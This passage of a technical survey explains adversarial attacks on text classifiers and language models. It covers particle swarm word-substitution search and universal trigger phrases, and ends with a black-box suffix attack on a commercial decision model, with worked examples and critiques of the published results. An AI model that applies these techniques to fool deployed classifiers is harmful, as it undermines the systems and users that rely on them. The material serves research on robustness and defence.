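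The program first moves the particle towards its own best position with probability P_i, copying each word from that position with the probability given by the sigmoid. Whether or not this move happens, the program then moves the particle towards the swarm's best position in the same way, with probability P_g. Over the 20 rounds, ω and P_i fall from 0.8 to 0.2 while P_g rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the particles explore separately at first and later gather around the best sentence.

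Take a particle at "the picture is a quiet joy". Its own best position is "the picture is a quiet pleasure", and the swarm's best is "the picture is a hushed pleasure". With the starting value of 0.8 for ω and an old velocity of 0.2 for every word, the update gives:

| Word | Matches | New velocity | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| picture | Both best positions | 0.16 + 0.40 = 0.56 | 64% |
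| quiet | Its own best only | 0.16 + 0 = 0.16 | 54% |
| joy | Neither | 0.16 − 0.40 = −0.24 | 44% |

The first step happens with probability 0.8 and can change only "joy", which becomes "pleasure" 44% of the time when the step happens. The second step happens with probability 0.2 and can change "quiet" to "hushed", as well as "joy" if it hasn't already changed. Over both steps, the probability is about 41% that "joy" becomes "pleasure" and about 11% that "quiet" becomes "hushed".

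Neither best position contains "silent", so movement alone can't produce "silent pleasure", and mutation has to introduce the missing word. The probability of mutation is 1 − 2E/D, or zero if that is negative, where E is the number of changed words and D is the length of the sentence. For a six-word sentence, the probability is one third after two changes and zero after three. The attack library TextAttack, in its reimplementation of the swarm, tries every substitute for every word and keeps the best one for each. It then picks one of these at random, favouring those that raise the score most.

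#### The direction of movement

The printed formula gives the highest probability of copying to a word that matches both best positions, although copying it changes nothing, and the lowest to a word that matches neither. TextAttack's word-comparison function has the opposite sign and uses 3 in place of 1. If the rest of the formula is the same, the probabilities in the example become 26%, 54% and 80%.

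However, according to a report on GitHub, the library calls its movement function with the two sentences in reverse order. The program therefore starts from the best sentence and copies the particle's own words into it, which would cancel the change of sign. Anyone who repeats the attack should check the direction in the code, because reversing it makes the search somewhat different.

### Success rates with three sources and three searches

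Zang and colleagues combined three sources of substitutes with three search methods and ran all nine attacks against a BiLSTM and BERT, using 1,000 inputs from each dataset. The genetic algorithm and the swarm both used 60 candidates and 20 rounds. The third method was the greedy search from PWWS, which chooses its substitutes in advance. An attack succeeded only if it made the model give the target label and changed no more than 25% of the words.

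The table gives success rates in per cent. "Word vectors" stands for neighbours in an embedding space that a language model has filtered.

| Substitutes and search | BiLSTM: IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI | BERT: IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, genetic | 86.9 | 67.7 | 44.4 | 87.5 | 66.2 | 44.3 |
| Word vectors, greedy | 80.9 | 69.0 | 47.7 | 62.5 | 56.2 | 42.4 |
| WordNet, genetic | 95.5 | 73.0 | 51.4 | 92.9 | 78.4 | 56.0 |
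| WordNet, greedy | 87.2 | 73.3 | 57.7 | 73.0 | 64.6 | 52.7 |
| WordNet, swarm | 98.7 | 79.2 | 61.8 | 96.2 | 80.9 | 62.6 |
| HowNet, greedy | 95.2 | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 66.3 |
| HowNet, swarm | 100.0 | 93.8 | 73.4 | 98.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 |

Two of the nine attacks, word vectors with the swarm and HowNet with the genetic algorithm, are missing because their rows in the preprint are identical in all six figures. At least one row is probably a copying error, since the paper gives the two attacks different rates of changed words. The HowNet row is more suspicious because it contradicts the paper's statement that HowNet consistently did better than the other sources.

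With HowNet substitutes, the swarm beat greedy search by 12.6 to 18.2 percentage points against BERT, the stronger model, but by only 3.0 to 6.1 points against the BiLSTM. Greedy search already succeeded so often against the BiLSTM on IMDB that there was little room for improvement, but this does not explain the small gain on SNLI.

With WordNet substitutes, the swarm beat the genetic algorithm by 2.5 to 10.4 points. When Zang and colleagues reduced the number of rounds or the population size, the swarm stayed ahead, especially under the tightest limits. But the two methods can use different numbers of queries in the same number of rounds, because the usual genetic algorithm picks one word per sentence and tests its substitutes, while the swarm's mutation tests the substitutes of all the words.

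### The quality of the altered texts

Zang and colleagues compared their attack with two earlier ones, one that combines word vectors with a genetic algorithm and one that combines WordNet with greedy search. They measured perplexity with the language model GPT-2. The results for BERT below also include HowNet with greedy search, which shows how much of the difference comes from the swarm search.

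| Attack on BERT | Words changed: IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI | Perplexity: IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, genetic | 7.41% | 10.41% | 13.04% | 106 | 314 | 226 |
| WordNet, greedy | 4.49% | 8.51% | 11.60% | 99 | 316 | 285 |
| HowNet, greedy | 3.97% | 8.14% | 10.09% | 92 | 279 | 208 |
| HowNet, swarm | 3.69% | 8.24% | 11.72% | 91 | 290 | 223 |

The swarm with HowNet generally did better than the two earlier attacks, but most of that advantage came from HowNet. When both searches used the same substitutes, greedy search changed fewer words than the swarm and produced less unusual text on SST-2 and SNLI. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the swarm, which also succeeded on texts where greedy search failed, since those texts may need more changes.

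The published examples vary in quality. In one film review, the attack changed "the best oliver stone flick" to "the bestest oliver stone flick" and "full of dread" to "ample of dread", and the model's label changed from positive to negative. In a more convincing example, the attack replaced "lack of tension" with "dearth of tension", and the model classified a negative sentence as positive.

An SNLI example is harder to count as a success because the model's new answer seems better than its original one. The first sentence says a woman holds a dog's leash, and the second says a man holds it. Replacing "dog" with "canine" in the second sentence changed the model's answer from "follows" to "contradicts".

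Three crowd workers judged each of 200 altered SST-2 sentences per attack. About 72% of the swarm's sentences kept their expected label, compared with 90% of the originals. The differences between the attacks were not statistically significant.

The workers also rated how natural the sentences were, from 1 ("machine generated") to 3 ("human written"). The originals averaged 2.30 and the swarm's sentences 2.21 and 2.18, with similar scores for the other attacks. None of the differences was significant here either. An average of 2.30 for human writing suggests the workers found it hard to tell human from machine writing, so the test may have been too weak to detect a difference.

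### Transfer and adversarial training

To test transfer, Zang and colleagues gave each model the sentences built to fool the other. The table shows how many of these sentences each model still classified correctly, so lower figures mean better transfer.

| Attack | BiLSTM to BERT: IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI | BERT to BiLSTM: IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, genetic | 81.9% | 70.6% | 61.3% | 86.6% | 65.7% | 49.7% |
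| WordNet, greedy | 77.3% | 64.9% | 65.3% | 81.6% | 58.7% | 45.2% |
| HowNet, swarm | 75.8% | 64.7% | 59.5% | 78.4% | 58.1% | 46.9% |

The swarm's texts transferred best to other models in five of the six tests, but on SST-2 the difference from WordNet with greedy search was less than one point. On IMDB, the attack fooled BERT on 98.7% of the reviews, but only about 22% of the resulting texts also fooled the BiLSTM. The swarm keeps word changes that lower one model's score, and a different model may rely on other words.

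Adversarial training offered little protection. Zang and colleagues added 692 altered sentences, equal to 10% of the original training set, to the BiLSTM's training data for SST-2 and attacked the retrained model. Training on the swarm's examples lowered the swarm's success rate from 93.8% to 90.9%. The rate fell to 89.5% when they selected only examples whose label a person would still accept. Validity therefore matters to defenders too, because a model trained on invalid examples learns wrong labels.

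The researchers conclude that the swarm's examples improved robustness more than those of the two earlier attacks. The figures only partly support this. Training on examples from the attack that combines WordNet with greedy search lowered that attack's success rate by 3.50 points, while training on the swarm's unselected examples lowered it by 3.13. No reduction exceeded 5.1 points, and the paper does not report how much the reductions would vary if the training were repeated.

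### What the extra success costs

Zang and colleagues measured success and text quality but not the number of queries, which may be where the swarm does worst. If a sentence has eight replaceable words with eleven substitutes each, a mutation that tries every substitute takes 88 queries. If all 60 particles mutate in all 20 rounds, the attack needs 105,600 queries for that sentence. With three substitutes per word, it needs 28,800, nearly half the number needed to test all 65,535 altered versions. The actual number is usually lower because the search stops early and heavily changed sentences do not mutate.

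Yoo and colleagues compared the search methods under the same constraints. They took replacement words from word vectors, HowNet and WordNet, and allowed each word to change only once. The swarm again had 60 particles and ran for up to 20 rounds. Unlike the original, their version checked the constraints after every movement as well as after replacements.

The next table gives their results for BERT with HowNet substitutes. Yelp contains long business reviews, and MR contains short film reviews. Each cell shows the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack.

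| Search | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 91.9%, 364 | 53.6%, 59 | 84.8%, 47 |
| Greedy, words ranked as in PWWS | 95.1%, 1,300 | 73.6%, 205 | 86.9%, 116 |
| Greedy, all words tested in every round | 93.2%, 3,668 | 78.6%, 214 | 87.3%, 77 |
| Beam search, 8 texts kept | 95.6%, 19,810 | 81.2%, 632 | 89.4%, 125 |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.3%, 11,015 | 80.0%, 1,670 | 89.0%, 477 |
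| Particle swarm | 96.6%, 62,346 | 82.4%, 2,039 | 89.1%, 398 |

On Yelp, the swarm used 171 times as many queries as the greedy search that used the fewest, and its success rate was 4.7 points higher. Across the experiments, it used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search on average, and its success rate was 1.2% higher. The 6.3 average excludes one outlier, the attack on BERT with SNLI and word vectors, where both methods succeeded on 20.1% of the texts but the swarm used 1,248 queries and beam search used 18. Including this case raises the ratio to 10.8.

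On MR, the swarm beat greedy search with the PWWS ranking by 8.8 points. A plain greedy search that tested every word in each round also beat the PWWS version, by 5.0 points, and needed only nine more queries. Beam search came within 1.2 points of the swarm. The swarm's large lead in Zang and colleagues' paper would therefore have looked much smaller against a better baseline than PWWS.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that such simple methods do well because attacks on models like BERT may be approximately submodular, meaning that each further change adds less the more changes the text already contains. Greedy search usually works well on such problems. Pairs like "silent pleasure", whose effect depends on using both words, would then be the exception.

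The swarm clearly beat beam search in some cases. With WordNet substitutes on Yelp, it fooled BERT on 74.9% of the texts, compared with 67.3% for beam search, but used about three times as many queries. The swarm may do better on long reviews with few substitutes per word, because an attacker then has to combine many small changes.

When the constraints allow very few substitutes, the choice of search method makes little difference to the success rate. With substitutes drawn from word vectors on MR, the genetic algorithm, the widest beam search and the swarm all had a 21.8% success rate against BERT, and the worst search had 17.0%. Switching to HowNet substitutes raised the swarm's success rate to 82.4%.

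#### With a limit on queries

An attacker on a commercial service can rarely make tens of thousands of queries per text. Yoo and colleagues therefore measured success under limits of up to 20,000 queries for Yelp and 3,000 for MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, greedy search with word ranking succeeded most often at low limits, but full greedy search and beam search did better at higher ones. The genetic algorithm and the particle swarm succeeded less often. On SNLI, ranking the words did not help, because the sentences are so short that the attacker can just as well start testing substitutes right away.

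They recommend greedy search with word ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or particle swarm search otherwise. For short texts, they clearly prefer beam search. The genetic algorithm offered little advantage over the widest beam search, using more queries in 11 of 15 comparisons and achieving a higher success rate in only one.

#### More changes than necessary

The swarm also altered more of the text than beam search did. To compare quality fairly, Yoo and colleagues looked only at texts on which every search had succeeded. On Yelp with HowNet substitutes, beam search changed 2.42% of the words when attacking BERT, while the swarm changed 6.08%. Perplexity rose by 21.4% with beam search and by 62.3% with the swarm.

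Zang and colleagues found the opposite on IMDB, where the swarm changed slightly fewer words than greedy search. The datasets, constraints and programs all differ, so the reason is unclear. But the swarm method is likely to make extra changes, because copying words from a good sentence also copies substitutes that contributed nothing to its score, and the search has no step that restores the original words.

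### A later swarm and a cheaper relative

TextAttack also contains LEAP, a swarm attack from 2023 that keeps the overall procedure but changes several parts. It draws many of the initial velocities from a Lévy distribution, which mostly gives small values and occasionally a very large one. Inertia depends on the particle's score. The lowest-scoring particle of the first round gets 0.2, and the value rises to 0.8 for scores just below that round's average. Particles at or above the average get a random value between 0.5 and 0.8. A low-scoring particle therefore keeps less of its old velocity and responds more to the best positions.

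LEAP also moves fewer words at once. The original version computes a separate probability for each word, so it selects three words for copying on average in a six-word sentence where every velocity is zero. LEAP applies softmax to all the velocities in the sentence, so the probabilities add up to 1 and it selects about one word per movement. This should reduce unnecessary changes.

LEAP always mutates a sentence by making the single best replacement in the whole sentence, as a full greedy search would. It still has to test every substitute for every word to find that replacement, so a mutation takes as many queries as before.

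Other population searches need fewer queries. The differential evolution that Boucher and colleagues used for invisible characters needs only about 350, because it creates new candidates without first checking which replacement is best. Many of its candidates are poor as a result, but this matters less when the attacker can place an invisible character almost anywhere.

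## Universal trigger phrases

The attacks described so far require a new search for each text. With a universal trigger, the attacker does all the searching in advance, then puts the same few words in front of every text.

### What makes a trigger universal

Wallace and colleagues define a universal trigger as a sequence of tokens that makes a model give a particular prediction when added to any input from a dataset. In practice, even strong triggers fail on some texts. The trigger can go before or after the original text, which stays unchanged.

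The idea comes from image classification. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a single faint pattern could make a classifier mislabel most of the photographs they added it to. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes later experiments in which the pattern dominated the classifier's decision and the photograph acted like noise. Researchers usually measure such patterns by their fooling ratio, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes.

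A trigger doesn't need any particular word in the text, whereas an attack built for one input depends on the words in that input. For example, replacing "quiet delight" with "silent pleasure" can't be done in a review that contains neither "quiet" nor "delight".

Universal triggers and backdoor triggers are both fixed phrases that produce a chosen label, but planting a backdoor requires the attacker to tamper with the model's training. For example, the attacker might add a few hundred reviews that contain an odd phrase and carry the label "negative". The model learns to associate the phrase with the label, so the attacker can choose almost any phrase. A universal trigger works on a model that nobody has tampered with, so the attacker has to find a phrase that exploits what the model learned from ordinary data. Training a new model on clean data removes the backdoor, but a universal trigger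 may still work because the new model learns much the same patterns.

| | Attack on one input | Universal trigger | Backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | One text | Any text, always in the same way | The training, then any text |
| When the attacker searches | For every text | Once, in advance | Not necessary |
| Works on an untampered model | Yes | Yes | No |

### How the search works

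Let t_adv be the trigger, t a text from the dataset, f the model and ỹ the label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the trigger that minimises

E_t [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

where the semicolon puts the trigger in front of the text, L is the same loss as in HotFlip but computed for the wanted label instead of the true one, and E_t is the average over the texts. Suppose the current trigger stands before three positive reviews, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.12, 0.05 and 0.30 for "negative". The losses are 2.12, 3.00 and 1.20, so the attacker has to reduce an average of 2.11.

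Wallace and colleagues do this with white-box access, in the following steps:

1. Choose the trigger's length and fill it with a neutral word, such as "the the the". Longer triggers work better but are easier to notice.
2. Put the trigger in front of a batch of texts that share a true label. For each trigger word, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the word's vector, and average it over the batch.
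3. Use the averaged gradient to estimate how the loss would change if each word in the vocabulary took that place.
4. Run the model with the most promising candidates and keep the one with the lowest actual loss. Then move on to the next place in the trigger, from left to right.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger settles.

The estimate in step 3 is HotFlip's, applied to word vectors and to a whole batch. If e is the current word's vector, e′ a candidate's vector and g the averaged gradient, the estimated change in the loss is

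(e′ − e) · g

where the dot means that the attacker multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The best candidate has the lowest value. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope.

Here is one replacement with invented two-dimensional vectors. The first trigger word is "the", with the vector (0.2, 0.1). Its gradients for the three reviews are (0.9, 0.1), (0.4, −0.8) and (0.2, −0.2), which average to g = (0.5, −0.3).

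| Candidate | Vector e′ | e′ − e | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| tapping | (−0.8, 0.5) | (−1.0, 0.4) | −0.50 − 0.12 = −0.62 |
| zoning | (−0.4, 0.9) | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.30 − 0.24 = −0.54 |
| quiet | (0.1, 0.6) | (−0.1, 0.5) | −0.05 − 0.15 = −0.20 |
| film | (0.4, 0.0) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 |

"Tapping" ranks first on average, although "zoning" is better for the second review alone (−0.88 against −0.72). The attacker then runs the model with both words. If the average loss falls from 2.11 to 1.90 with "tapping" and to 1.70 with "zoning", the attacker keeps "zoning", even though it ranked second in the estimate.

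The product e · g is the same for every candidate, so ranking the whole vocabulary takes one dot product per word. Wallace and colleagues note that this takes less computation than running the model once.

The trigger search tested 20 candidates per position for film reviews and 40 for SNLI. Testing several candidates greatly improved the results, but adding beam search brought little or no further benefit in classification. One reason may be that many triggers work about equally well, since searches from different starting points ended with similar losses.

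### A parallel method: step and project

*Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2019) presents a similar attack, developed in parallel. It moves each trigger word's vector a step along the gradient and then replaces the word with the one whose vector is nearest by angle, rather than ranking the vocabulary. In the example above, a step of size 1 against the gradient takes "the" from (0.2, 0.1) to (−0.3, 0.4), and "zoning" replaces it because its vector points most nearly in that direction.

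The attacker steps against the gradient to reach a particular label, or along it to move away from the true one. Wallace and colleagues tried a variant using Euclidean distance instead of the angle, and found that their own estimate converged faster.

Behjati and colleagues attacked three classifiers on AG News without choosing a target label. The mean-LSTM averages the network's outputs over all the words, while the plain LSTM uses only the last output.

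| Words added at the beginning | LSTM | Mean-LSTM | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.42% | 92.80% | 93.23% |
| 1 | 49.72% | 87.92% | 89.07% |
| 3 | 25.35% | 25.23% | 28.53% |
| 5 | 25.84% | 25.00% | 25.01% |

The test set has four topics of equal size, so a model that gives every item the same label scores 25%. Three-word triggers brought all three classifiers close to that score. The published triggers for the plain LSTM all pushed it toward the science and technology label, and the single word "abandonware" cut its accuracy to 49.72%.

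The one-word result highlighted in the paper's abstract holds only for the plain LSTM and only when the word comes at the beginning of the text. The same model was still 88.72% accurate when the word came at the end and 92% accurate when it came in the middle. With five words, the position hardly mattered.

Science and technology was the easiest label to target. One word aimed at it reduced accuracy to 55.65%, while one word aimed at any of the other three topics reduced accuracy only to between 79% and 85%. Behjati and colleagues suggest this is because science news has many technical terms that other news rarely contains.

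### Results on film reviews

A trigger such as "amazing" would trivially make a negative review look positive, and it might also change the true label. Wallace and colleagues therefore barred the search from using any word on a published list of sentiment words.

For a BiLSTM trained on SST-2, the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words to the start of positive reviews reduced the model's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Trigger length also affected the results. On positive reviews, a one-word trigger reduced accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%.

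They also attacked a classifier based on ELMo, a language model that computes a word's vector from the sentence around it. ELMo has no fixed list of word vectors to rank, so they searched over characters. A meaningless string of four characters reduced accuracy from 89.1% to 51.5% on positive reviews, and another reduced it from 90.1% to 52.2% on negative ones.

The search used one set of reviews and the test another, so the triggers also work on texts that the attacker has never seen.

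### Results on sentence pairs

In SNLI, the first sentence is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. Wallace and colleagues put a single trigger word in front of the hypothesis. They found the trigger words by averaging the gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA), both of which compare the words of the two sentences. They then tested the trigger words on a third model not used in the search, a version of DA with ELMo vectors. The table shows accuracy with some of these words.

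| Right answer | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | none | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| Follows | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Follows | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neither | none | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| Neither | nobody | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| Contradicts | none | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| Contradicts | joyously | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |

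Putting "nobody" in front raised the share of pairs that the DA model wrongly labeled "contradicts", among those whose correct label was "follows", from 1.96% to 99.43%.

The words worked almost as well on the held-out model. This is an easy test of transfer, because that model has the same architecture as one of the two used in the search, and all three were trained on the same dataset.

Pairs whose correct answer was "contradicts" were much harder to attack. The five best words lowered accuracy on them by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect the models lean towards "follows" when the two sentences share many words. A trigger is the same for every pair, so it can't increase the overlap in any particular one.

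### Why a single word is enough

Wallace and colleagues traced the SNLI triggers to the training data. Crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, and a quick way to contradict a scene is to write that nobody is there or that everyone is asleep. Words like "nobody" and "asleep" therefore appear mostly under the contradiction label, and a model can learn to predict that label from them without comparing the two sentences.

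To measure the connection between a word and a label, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of a fraction that compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. Suppose each label covers a third of the hypotheses and a word occurs in 900 of them, 870 of which are contradictions. The fraction is 0.967 / 0.333 = 2.9 and its logarithm is 1.06, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally common labels. A word spread evenly over the labels has a PMI of 0. To keep very rare words from heading the list, 100 was added to each count.

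"Nobody" has the highest PMI with "contradicts" of any word in SNLI. The other nine triggers listed for that label, including "cats", "sleeping" and "aliens", rank in the top 3%. The match is looser for "follows", where "conspicuous" and "environments" rank in the bottom third, but triggers for that label also worked badly.

In a more direct test, Wallace and colleagues skipped the search and put the words with the highest PMI for "contradicts" before hypotheses that followed from the premise. The DA model's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". An attacker who has the dataset can therefore find strong SNLI triggers by counting words, without access to a model.

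This explanation doesn't cover every trigger. When Wallace and colleagues built triggers for question-answering models from high-PMI words, the results were only slightly better than without such words. They did not run the PMI test on film reviews, so it is less certain why "zoning tapping fiennes" works.

### Does "nobody" change the right answer?

Behjati and colleagues' definition requires validity, meaning that a human reader would still place the altered text in its original class. Wallace and colleagues do not include this condition in their definition, and they report no test with readers.

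Adding the trigger "nobody" to the start of a hypothesis can change the correct answer. For example, the hypothesis "a woman bakes a pie" follows from the premise "a woman bakes a pie in her kitchen", but the trigger turns it into "nobody a woman bakes a pie". A reader who treats "nobody" as a stray word will still answer "follows", while one who tries to repair the sentence may arrive at "nobody bakes a pie", which contradicts the premise. If the hypothesis is a fragment such as "baking a pie", the trigger produces "nobody baking a pie", a clear denial.

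So the true label probably changes in some cases, but hardly in 99% of them. Most hypotheses are full sentences that already have a subject, so "nobody" doesn't fit into them grammatically. The result for "tv" is even more convincing, because "tv a woman bakes a pie" can't be read as denying that a woman bakes a pie. At most, the extra word adds something that isn't in the premise, which would make "neither" the right answer.

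However, that possibility weakens other results. With "sad" in front of the hypothesis, the DA model labeled 94.19% of the pairs that should have been "follows" as "neither". If a reader takes the words to mean that the woman is sad, the model is correct, because the premise doesn't say how she feels. Almost any meaningful word can add an unsupported claim.

Contradiction pairs are a safer test, since an extra detail rarely removes a contradiction, and the triggers achieved much less on them. The most dramatic SNLI figures therefore come from the pairs where it is most doubtful that the original label still holds. These figures are good evidence that the models relied on single words, but they probably overstate how often the models mislabel the altered text.

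### Triggers that read like English

The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" is obviously not part of a review. So in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) restricted the search to phrases that a text generator can produce. Their generator is an adversarially regularised autoencoder (ARAE), trained on a large collection of English sentences. It turns a list of random numbers, the noise vector, into a more compact code, and a decoder turns the code into words. Similar noise vectors tend to give similar phrases.

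The attacker changes the noise vector instead of the words:

1. Draw a random noise vector n₀ and generate a phrase from it.
2. Put the phrase in front of a batch of texts and compute the classifier's loss for the true label.
3. Trace the gradient of the loss back through the generator to the noise vector. Choosing a word is an abrupt step with no gradient, so Song and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation.
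4. Move the vector in the direction that raises the loss. If it ends up more than a distance of 10 from n₀, pull it back to that limit, because distant vectors produce poor English.
5. Repeat 1,000 times, and run the whole procedure from 256 different starting points.

The attacker scores each of the 256 phrases as m₁ + 0.05 × m₂ and chooses the one with the lowest score. m₁ is the classifier's remaining accuracy, and m₂ is the phrase's average loss per token under GPT-2, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. For eight-word triggers on negative reviews, the chosen phrase reduced accuracy to 8.55% and had a GPT-2 loss of 6.65, for a score of 0.418. The phrase that reduced accuracy the most, to 7.68%, had a loss of 8.88 and a score of 0.521. The chosen phrase therefore leaves accuracy less than one percentage point higher, but its perplexity is about 770 instead of about 7,200.

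The three-word trigger "combined energy efficiency" reduced an LSTM's accuracy on negative SST-2 reviews from 82.57% to 19.96%. The eight-word trigger "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" reduced its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.00% to 26.95%. These phrases are closer to natural English than a list of unrelated words, but they would still look strange at the start of a film review.

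Crowd workers rated the results, with five judgements for each item. When they saw a natural trigger next to one from the method by Wallace and colleagues, 77.78% of the judgements called the natural one more natural and 10.93% the other. With a review or hypothesis attached to both, the figures were 61.16% and 21.69%. The workers also judged texts one at a time:

| Text | "Natural" | "Unnatural" | "Not sure" |
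|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.11% | 14.40% | 2.49% |
| With a natural trigger | 44.27% | 50.49% | 5.24% |
| With an unrestricted trigger | 22.84% | 72.00% | 5.16% |

The natural triggers did clearly better than the unrestricted ones, but half of the judgements were still unfavourable. The workers earned one cent per assignment, which gave them little reason to read closely. They also didn't label the text, so the study doesn't test validity.

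On SNLI, natural wording can make a trigger less valid, because the added phrase can change the correct label. The trigger "he was jailed" reduced accuracy to 0.06% on pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise. But the premise doesn't mention anyone going to jail, so a reader who takes the phrase seriously should no longer answer "follows". Another trigger, "there is no", can turn a hypothesis into its opposite. Readers are more likely to read a fluent phrase as part of the message than a nonsense word, which they can ignore as noise.

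The natural triggers also transferred across models and datasets. Those built against the LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy by 13.91% on positive reviews and 51.19% on negative ones. Triggers built on SST-2 also worked on an LSTM trained on IMDB, and vice versa, lowering accuracy by between 18% and 34%.

### Filtering by grammar and perplexity

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original search and adds two filters. The first allows only three-word triggers that fit a common grammatical pattern, such as adverb, adjective, noun. The second scores each phrase by the classifier's loss for the true label, which the attacker wants to raise, minus 0.00005 times the phrase's perplexity under GPT-2. This penalty is only 0.05 for a phrase with a perplexity of 1,000 but 2.5 for one with 50,000, so it mainly removes the most improbable word combinations. The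 search tests 100 candidates for each position in the trigger and keeps five triggers in the beam.

Arockiaraj and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy fell from about 91% to 4% on positive reviews and from about 89% to 12% on negative ones. These accuracies are far lower than the 29.1% and 23.6% that Wallace and colleagues reached with three words, but Arockiaraj and colleagues did not exclude sentiment words. Their triggers include "irredeemably disgusting garbage" in one direction and "wondrously radiant vitality" in the other.

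A favourable review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" has no obvious true label. A reader may take the opening as the verdict, so a classifier that answers "negative" isn't clearly wrong. Even the handwritten trigger "bad bad bad" reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 0.38. The original search, run without its ban on sentiment words, found "sucks lifeless lifeless", which reduced accuracy to 0.09. Much of the apparent gain over the 2019 results probably comes from dropping the ban.

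They also tried to make the classifier more robust. In each of 100 rounds, they generated new triggers against the current model, added them to the start of training reviews, kept the correct labels, and trained the model further. Generating new triggers each round is important. Zhang and colleagues report that training image classifiers on a fixed set of universal patterns gave marginal protection because the models learned to resist only those patterns.

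According to the abstract, the training raised accuracy under attack from 0.12 to 0.48. The table of results has slightly different figures:

| Training data in each round | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Original reviews, plus copies of 60% with triggers | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Original reviews, plus copies of all with triggers | 0.78 | 0.33 |
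| Only reviews with triggers | 0.84 | 0.49 |

The best version lost no accuracy on ordinary reviews but still misclassified about half of the attacked ones. Arockiaraj and colleagues conclude that the weakness came from the dataset rather than the model. They also mention considerable randomness in training and evaluation, so the differences between versions may not be reliable.

### What naturalness costs

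Song and colleagues give the clearest measure of how much the text generator weakens the attack, because they attacked the same LSTM with and without it and banned listed sentiment words in both cases. They also chose triggers without a gradient, taking the best of 256 random phrases from the generator or the best of 256 random word sequences. The table shows the LSTM's remaining accuracy on SST-2, in per cent, for triggers of three, five and eight words.

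| Trigger | Positive reviews: 3 | 5 | 8 | Negative reviews: 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, gradient search | 43.01 | 25.85 | 26.95 | 19.96 | 17.11 | 8.55 |
| Natural, best of 256 | 54.46 | 50.28 | 43.23 | 66.78 | 43.75 | 39.69 |
| Any words, gradient search | 18.92 | 10.67 | 15.51 | 9.10 | 5.26 | 2.85 |
| Any words, best of 256 | 49.17 | 47.19 | 41.58 | 32.79 | 23.90 | 20.07 |

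With three words, natural wording weakens the attack by 24 points on positive reviews and 11 on negative ones. With eight words, the loss falls to 11 and 6 points. A longer phrase gives the generator more room to fit harmful words into something like a sentence, but it is also more conspicuous in a short review.

These figures may overstate the unrestricted search's lead over the generator, since part of it may come from words that praise or criticise the film. One of the search's triggers for negative reviews is "vividly riveting soar", so "riveting" evidently wasn't on the list of banned words. The search can exploit such gaps more easily than a generator that has to produce a whole phrase.

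Among the 256 natural candidates for negative reviews, naturalness and attack success were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.08 between the classifier's remaining accuracy and GPT-2 loss. Song and colleagues infer that there is no inherent trade-off between the two. But the correlation covers only phrases that the generator had already produced. Most of the loss in attack success comes earlier, from excluding all the combinations that the generator would never write.

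On SNLI pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise, the searches with and without a naturalness constraint both reduced accuracy to almost zero. The best of 256 random phrases did too, leaving at most 0.09%. On contradiction pairs, five-word triggers reduced accuracy to 40.07% with the constraint and 13.44% without it.

### Universal suffixes for models that do many tasks

Each classifier in these experiments performs a single task, so a trigger found on one is useful only for that task. A language model that is given its task as a written question can classify news in one application and sort patents in another, so one phrase might affect both.

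*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested this on Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. Jev is a "typed decision model", which answers a developer's question with a probability for each permitted option instead of text. The question and the content to classify arrive in separate fields, and the attacker can change only the content. Because Jev returns probabilities, this is a soft-label black-box attack.

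Without a gradient, the attacker makes random word-level edits to a short suffix and keeps the versions that work best. To make the suffix universal, the attacker scores each version by the average probability of the wrong answer over ten training documents. The suffix has at most 32 tokens and may not contain words that name the subject. If the question is whether a news item is about sports, for example, "sport", "team" and "league" are forbidden. This rule, like the 2019 ban on sentiment words, is meant to keep the suffix from changing the true label.

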